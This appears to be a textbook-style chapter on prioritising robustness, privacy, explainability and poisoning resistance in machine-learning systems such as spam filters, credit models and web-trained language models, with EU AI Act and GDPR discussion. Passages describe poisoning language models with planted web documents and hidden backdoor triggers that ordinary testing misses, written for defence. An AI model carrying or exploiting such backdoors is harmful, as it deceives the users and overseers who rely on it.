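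In the second kind, the first attacker's results supply information that the second one needs. A spammer may send thousands of test messages before finding one that gets through, then discard the rest. Those discarded messages and their scores would be valuable to someone who wants to copy the filter, because they show how it behaves. The copy could help a third person prepare a membership attack. The spammer could sell the records or split the cost of the queries.

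Duddu and colleagues predicted five new cases of collusion and confirmed them in experiments. The experiments don't show how often real attackers cooperate this way, but the researchers point to criminal markets where thieves already sell stolen data for others to use. A provider that limits how many test messages a spammer can send, or gives less detailed scores, also reduces what the spammer can sell.

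## Which property should come first in which setting?

Making a spam filter's scores less detailed hinders spammers and people who want to copy the filter, but it also gives a charity a poorer explanation of why its newsletter went to junk. An email provider that cannot have every property in full has to decide which to secure first and which to favour when two conflict. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations from the US standards institute NIST, states that some properties matter more than others in a given situation, but does not rank them.

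Which property should come first depends mostly on who can write to the training data, who can craft inputs, who sees the outputs and explanations, how accurate the labels are, and whether the developer keeps the data and is allowed to show it to anyone.

### How the answers change the order

If outsiders who benefit from errors can add training examples, resistance to corrupted training data becomes more important. Tracing errors back to training examples also becomes less reliable, because an attacker can plant redundant examples. If only trusted staff can add examples, the provider can put little effort into this defence and rely on tracing.

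For crafted inputs, the number of attempts matters as much as the attacker's skill. If each attempt has a probability $q$ of fooling the model, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each attempt has a $q=1\%$ chance of succeeding, a spammer who sends 500 versions of a message has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one through, while a loan applicant who can apply five times has a 4.9% chance. A spammer who learns from each failure will do better. The same model could therefore be robust enough for a bank but far too weak for a mail service.

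Hiding information matters more as more people see the outputs. In *Implementing Responsible AI*, a catalogue of tensions between ethical principles, Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) advise designers to consider who needs to understand a system and what information they should get. An engineer may need gradients and influence scores, while a customer may need a one-sentence explanation. If the outputs describe named people, preventing inferences about them matters even when few people see the outputs, as with the settings that reveal a user's pregnancy.

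Inaccurate labels make it hard to measure anything else. Suppose a filter misclassifies 2% of messages, and 5% of the test labels are wrong, independently of the filter's errors. The filter and the labels disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in

$$0.02\times0.95+0.98\times0.05=6.8\%$$

of cases. In 72% of those disagreements the label is wrong and the filter is right. A provider in this position should find and correct bad labels before it pays for other defences. Sanderson and colleagues report that resistance to accidental label errors usually improves accuracy, whereas resistance to attacks often reduces it.

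The data an email provider keeps determines which explanations are possible. Its engineers can trace errors only to that data, and outsiders may have to accept a summary. The provider must decide early what to keep, since it cannot recover deleted mail when an error appears a year later.

The answers often favour different properties. The provider then has to compare how likely each failure is, how much harm it would do and whether anyone could repair it afterwards.

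### An in-house classifier on curated data

The email provider's support department might use a model to send customers' questions to the billing, technical or legal team. Trained employees have labelled 20,000 old questions. Customers write the questions but gain nothing from reaching the wrong team, and only staff see the results, so the ability to trace errors should come first. If refund requests keep going to the legal team, an engineer can find the examples responsible, correct them and retrain the model several times at little expense.

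Careful labelling still leaves mistakes. If a second employee checks 400 random labels and finds 20 wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 7%. The whole set would then contain between 600 and 1,400 wrong labels, enough to justify a systematic search.

The main drawback is that the department has to keep customers' questions for as long as it uses a model trained on them, and restrict who can read those questions. A simple model that gives each word a weight may be accurate enough for this job, in which case the department gives up almost nothing by choosing a model whose internals people can read.

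If the model began to approve refunds by itself, robustness to altered inputs would become the first priority, because customers would gain from finding wording that gets a refund approved. If the provider had to delete questions after 30 days, its engineers would have to depend on the model's internals.

### A spam or malware filter

In spam and malware detection, robustness normally comes first because attackers can alter their inputs as often as they like. The provider should test the detector against the changes that attackers actually make, such as rewording a message or padding a malicious file.

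Even a small loss of accuracy in a spam filter affects many people. If a provider handles 10 million genuine messages a day, a defence that raises the share sent to junk from 0.1% to 0.2% misplaces another 10,000 daily. Adversarial training may also make it easier to tell whose mail the filter learned from. A charity whose newsletter is marked as junk will have to accept a short explanation, because a list of word weights would also help spammers.

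Resistance to corrupted training data should come first for a spam filter that retrains automatically on reports from the public. Poisoning that data can send everyone's genuine mail to junk, which does more harm than a spammer rewording messages to get one campaign through. A malware detector trained on labels from the company's own analysts is less exposed to false reports, although attackers can still submit misleading files.

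The provider must retrain the model often because attackers adapt, but each new batch of data gives them another chance to poison the training set. Sanderson and colleagues warn that updating training data without thorough testing can make a system unstable. The provider should test each new version on a fixed set of trusted messages before release.

### A language model trained on web text

Developers that train on text collected from the web should put resistance to corrupted training data first, with protection of sensitive information a close second. Anyone who can publish a web page or post a comment can add to the training data, and the examples are unlabeled and too numerous for people to read them all. In one study, 250 planted documents were enough to create a simple backdoor.

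Robustness and privacy conflict less when a model is trained on web pages than they do in other settings. Both depend on work that the developer does before training, since backdoors and memorized facts are hard to remove afterwards. A single pass through the text can record each page's source, discard suspicious pages and delete phone numbers. The two properties do conflict if the developer keeps the original text for later investigations, because that text still contains personal details.

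A filter for poisoned training data discards mostly clean text. Suppose a collection of a billion pages contains 10,000 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 95% of those but also discards 3% of the clean pages. It removes 9,500 poisoned pages and about 30 million clean ones, or more than 3,000 clean pages for each poisoned one. Many of the discarded clean pages will be unusual, so the model will learn less about rare subjects. The 500 poisoned pages that remain may still be enough to create a backdoor, so the developer also has to test the finished model.

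Privacy should come first for a hospital that fine-tunes the model on patients' messages, because the messages contain sensitive facts and few outsiders can add to or change them. If an email provider lets the model act on users' mail, robustness to hostile instructions comes first.

### A credit decision

For loan decisions, readable model internals should come first, because a bank needs to know what its model did before it can give a rejected applicant an accurate reason. She needs that reason to correct a mistake or contest the decision. She can't change the training data and can apply only a few times, so she has little opportunity to attack the model.

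In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of how an automated decision of this kind used their personal data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

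Suppose a bank gives each applicant 20 points, adds 2 for every €100 of monthly income, subtracts 10 for each payment missed in the past year, and lends to anyone with at least 60. An applicant with an income of €2,500 and two missed payments gets

$$20+50-20=50$$

A bank can tell a rejected applicant that one fewer missed payment, or €500 more income, would have led to approval. An auditor can check either statement by running the model on the changed data, even if the model is a neural network. But the bank chooses which changes to mention and could leave out an embarrassing one, such as a different postcode. The auditor needs access to the model's internals, or many more test cases, to find any changes the bank left out.

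The two statements also show that the bank gives one missed payment the same weight as €500 of monthly income. Enough such explanations would let a competitor copy the formula or borrowers game it, and could also expose training records. A bank that chooses a simpler model to make explanations easier may lose some accuracy, though Sanderson and colleagues note that this doesn't always happen.

The bank can't use these risks as a reason to refuse every explanation. If the bank believes the required information includes trade secrets or other people's personal data, the Court of Justice requires it to give that information to the supervisory authority or a court. The authority or court then decides how much the applicant may see. The Court of Justice also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

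#### A bank that changed one property

Cresswell uses a fictional bank, SiloBank, to argue that organisations should consider all these properties together. Its developers build a model for credit card applications. One team approves the model's robustness and explanations, and another finds no bias. The privacy team asks for more protection, so the developers retrain the model with differential privacy, and the bank deploys it. Months later, newspapers report that a married couple with shared finances received different decisions. The bank's auditors find that the model heavily disadvantages women.

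Private training can cause this because it limits how strongly each record can change the parameters. Suppose 90 applications from men each push one parameter up by 0.5, while 10 from women each push it down by 6 because the model fits them badly. The net push is 15 downwards. If private training caps every push at 1, the men's total stays at 45 upwards but the women's shrinks to 10 downwards. The parameter now moves up, and the model fits the women's applications even worse.

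The case is invented, so it illustrates the danger without showing how common it is. Accuracy for different groups is not one of the five properties, but a change made for privacy affected it. Retraining could have damaged the explanations too. Cresswell cites 2024 work by Saifullah and colleagues, who found that private training made explanations much less faithful across many kinds of models and data.

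SiloBank's clearest mistake was to release the retrained model without repeating the earlier tests. Applicants saw only a decision and a reason, so the bank could also have run a membership attack on those outputs to see whether it might protect its customers without private training. Removing the most exposed customers from the data would have been a poor substitute because, as Cresswell notes, the exposure shifts to another group.

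Organised fraud could change a bank's priorities. If criminals can submit thousands of applications with forged payslips, robustness to altered inputs becomes as urgent as it is for a spam filter. The bank would still owe honest applicants an explanation, but it might describe their own data in detail and say less about its fraud checks.

### A downloaded model with unknown training data

Suppose the email provider builds its next filter on a downloaded language model whose developer has published nothing about the training data. The provider can't trace the model's errors to that data or limit what an attacker might have planted in it. It can only study the finished model, so readable internals should come first, mainly to help it look for backdoors.

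Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor. If the trigger phrase occurs in one message in a million, a test on 100,000 messages has only a 9.5% chance of including it, and an engineer would still have to notice a single wrong verdict. Probes and comparisons with trusted messages may do better.

Such checks take skilled staff and computing time, and they can miss a backdoor. The provider therefore also needs safeguards outside the model. For example, it could keep using its old filter on messages from new senders.

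It may be better to choose another model that is slightly less accurate but has published training data, so that the provider can trace errors, as researchers did with OLMo. If a company offers its model only through an online service, customers can't inspect the internals and must rely on tests and the company's assurances. If the provider fine-tunes a downloaded model on users' mail and then publishes the new model, privacy should come first.

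### The five cases compared

| Setting | What comes first | Main cost | What would change the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house classifier, curated data | Traceable errors | Keeping customers' records | Automatic refunds, or a duty to delete records |
| Spam or malware filter | Resistance to altered inputs | More genuine items blocked, briefer explanations | Automatic retraining on public reports |
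| Language model trained on web text | Resistance to corrupted training data | Loss of honest and unusual text | Fine-tuning on private records, or power to act on mail |
| Credit decision | Readable internals | Easier copying and gaming, possibly lower accuracy | Large-scale fraud |
| Downloaded model, unknown data | Readable internals | Skilled staff, and a remaining risk of backdoors | Published training data, or access only through a service |

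The decision about web text is the most evenly balanced. A developer who expects few attacks but whose collection contains a lot of personal information could reasonably put privacy first.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. These include systems used in credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement, but not ordinary spam filters. The Act distinguishes the developer of a system from the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

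*Article 13* of the Act (European Commission online edition) requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the developer has tested and, "where applicable", describe what the system can provide to explain its output. This information goes to the deployer, so a bank could receive it without disclosing it to people who might attack the model.

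*Article 15* in the same edition requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and covers accidental faults as well as attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, notes that both can affect the model, its inputs or its training data. Article 15 lists data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, and requires measures against them "where appropriate". It doesn't rank these threats, and its list omits the inference of sensitive facts from permitted information.

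Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products. Most systems already in use by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A bank that introduces a credit model before December 2027 may therefore avoid these duties for years, although data protection law already applies to it. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

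*Article 86* of the Commission's edition contains a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer relies on the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone. That person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The GDPR right in the Austrian case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 could also help an applicant whose file a bank employee reviewed. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from a European consumer organisation, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

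The date Article 86 becomes usable is less clear. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, shows that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026 and that the amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the classification rules for uses such as credit start only in December 2027. An applicant who wants an explanation before then has a firmer basis in the GDPR.

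The 2026 regulation also addresses a conflict like SiloBank's. A bank that wants to check whether private training has made its model less accurate for an ethnic minority needs data on ethnicity, which EU law treats as sensitive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the new rules let developers and deployers of any AI system use such data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. The rules don't require anyone to check for bias, so the bank still has to decide whether the benefit justifies holding the data.

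European law settles some conflicts and leaves others open. A bank must give an explanation to an applicant who has a right to one, and an authority or court decides how to balance that right against trade secrets and other people's data. By contrast, the bank and its developers largely decide how much accuracy to give up for robustness, or how much detail to remove from scores to protect privacy. The legal requirement to be "appropriate" limits their freedom but gives them little guidance without finished standards. NIST also leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgment.

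These rules give the charity little help. The GDPR protects only natural persons, and the AI Act does not class an ordinary spam filter as high-risk. An email provider would explain its filter's decision on the newsletter mainly as a service to its customers.

### Does a ranking excuse neglect?

An organisation could use a ranking to justify ignoring the property ranked last. Sanderson and colleagues warn that developers may resolve a tension by letting one principle dominate, without weighing the risks and benefits. NIST describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which seems to conflict with any ranking. A filter that resists every spammer would still be unacceptable if it revealed users' medical letters.

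A weighted average makes this danger easy to see. Suppose a provider gives robustness 90% of the weight and privacy 10%. Filter A scores 95 out of 100 for robustness and 10 for privacy, while filter B scores 85 and 80. The averages are

$$0.9\times95+0.1\times10=86.5,\qquad 0.9\times85+0.1\times80=84.5$$

Filter A ranks first, although it protects almost nobody's mail. If the provider first requires a score of at least 50 on each property, it has to choose B. A ranking is therefore safe only among systems that meet a minimum standard for every relevant property, including accuracy.

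Cresswell similarly advises organisations to list the relevant properties before development begins and rank them together with developers, users and the people whom the model will be used to judge. After each change, the organisation should measure the effect on every property, because the model may no longer meet a minimum that it met before. A written ranking also helps auditors spot neglect, since they can compare the tests the organisation promised with those it carried out.

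The people who set the minimums can still set them too low. The customers who pay for a filter care most about spam, while the users whose messages it might reveal may not know about the risk. Some properties also lack a good test. In *Measure*, part of a playbook for its framework, NIST asks organisations to document risks that they will not or cannot measure. A provider that can't tell what others could infer from its filter should say so rather than record a pass.

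Sometimes no available model meets every minimum. Cresswell accepts that improving two conflicting properties at once may be close to impossible in some cases. NIST's *Manage*, another part of the playbook, has organisations decide whether to deploy a model at all. A bank can return to human loan officers, but an email service without a spam filter would be nearly unusable. The provider may have to run a filter that misses one of its minimums, tell users which one, and restrict the filter's data or outputs until it has a better model.
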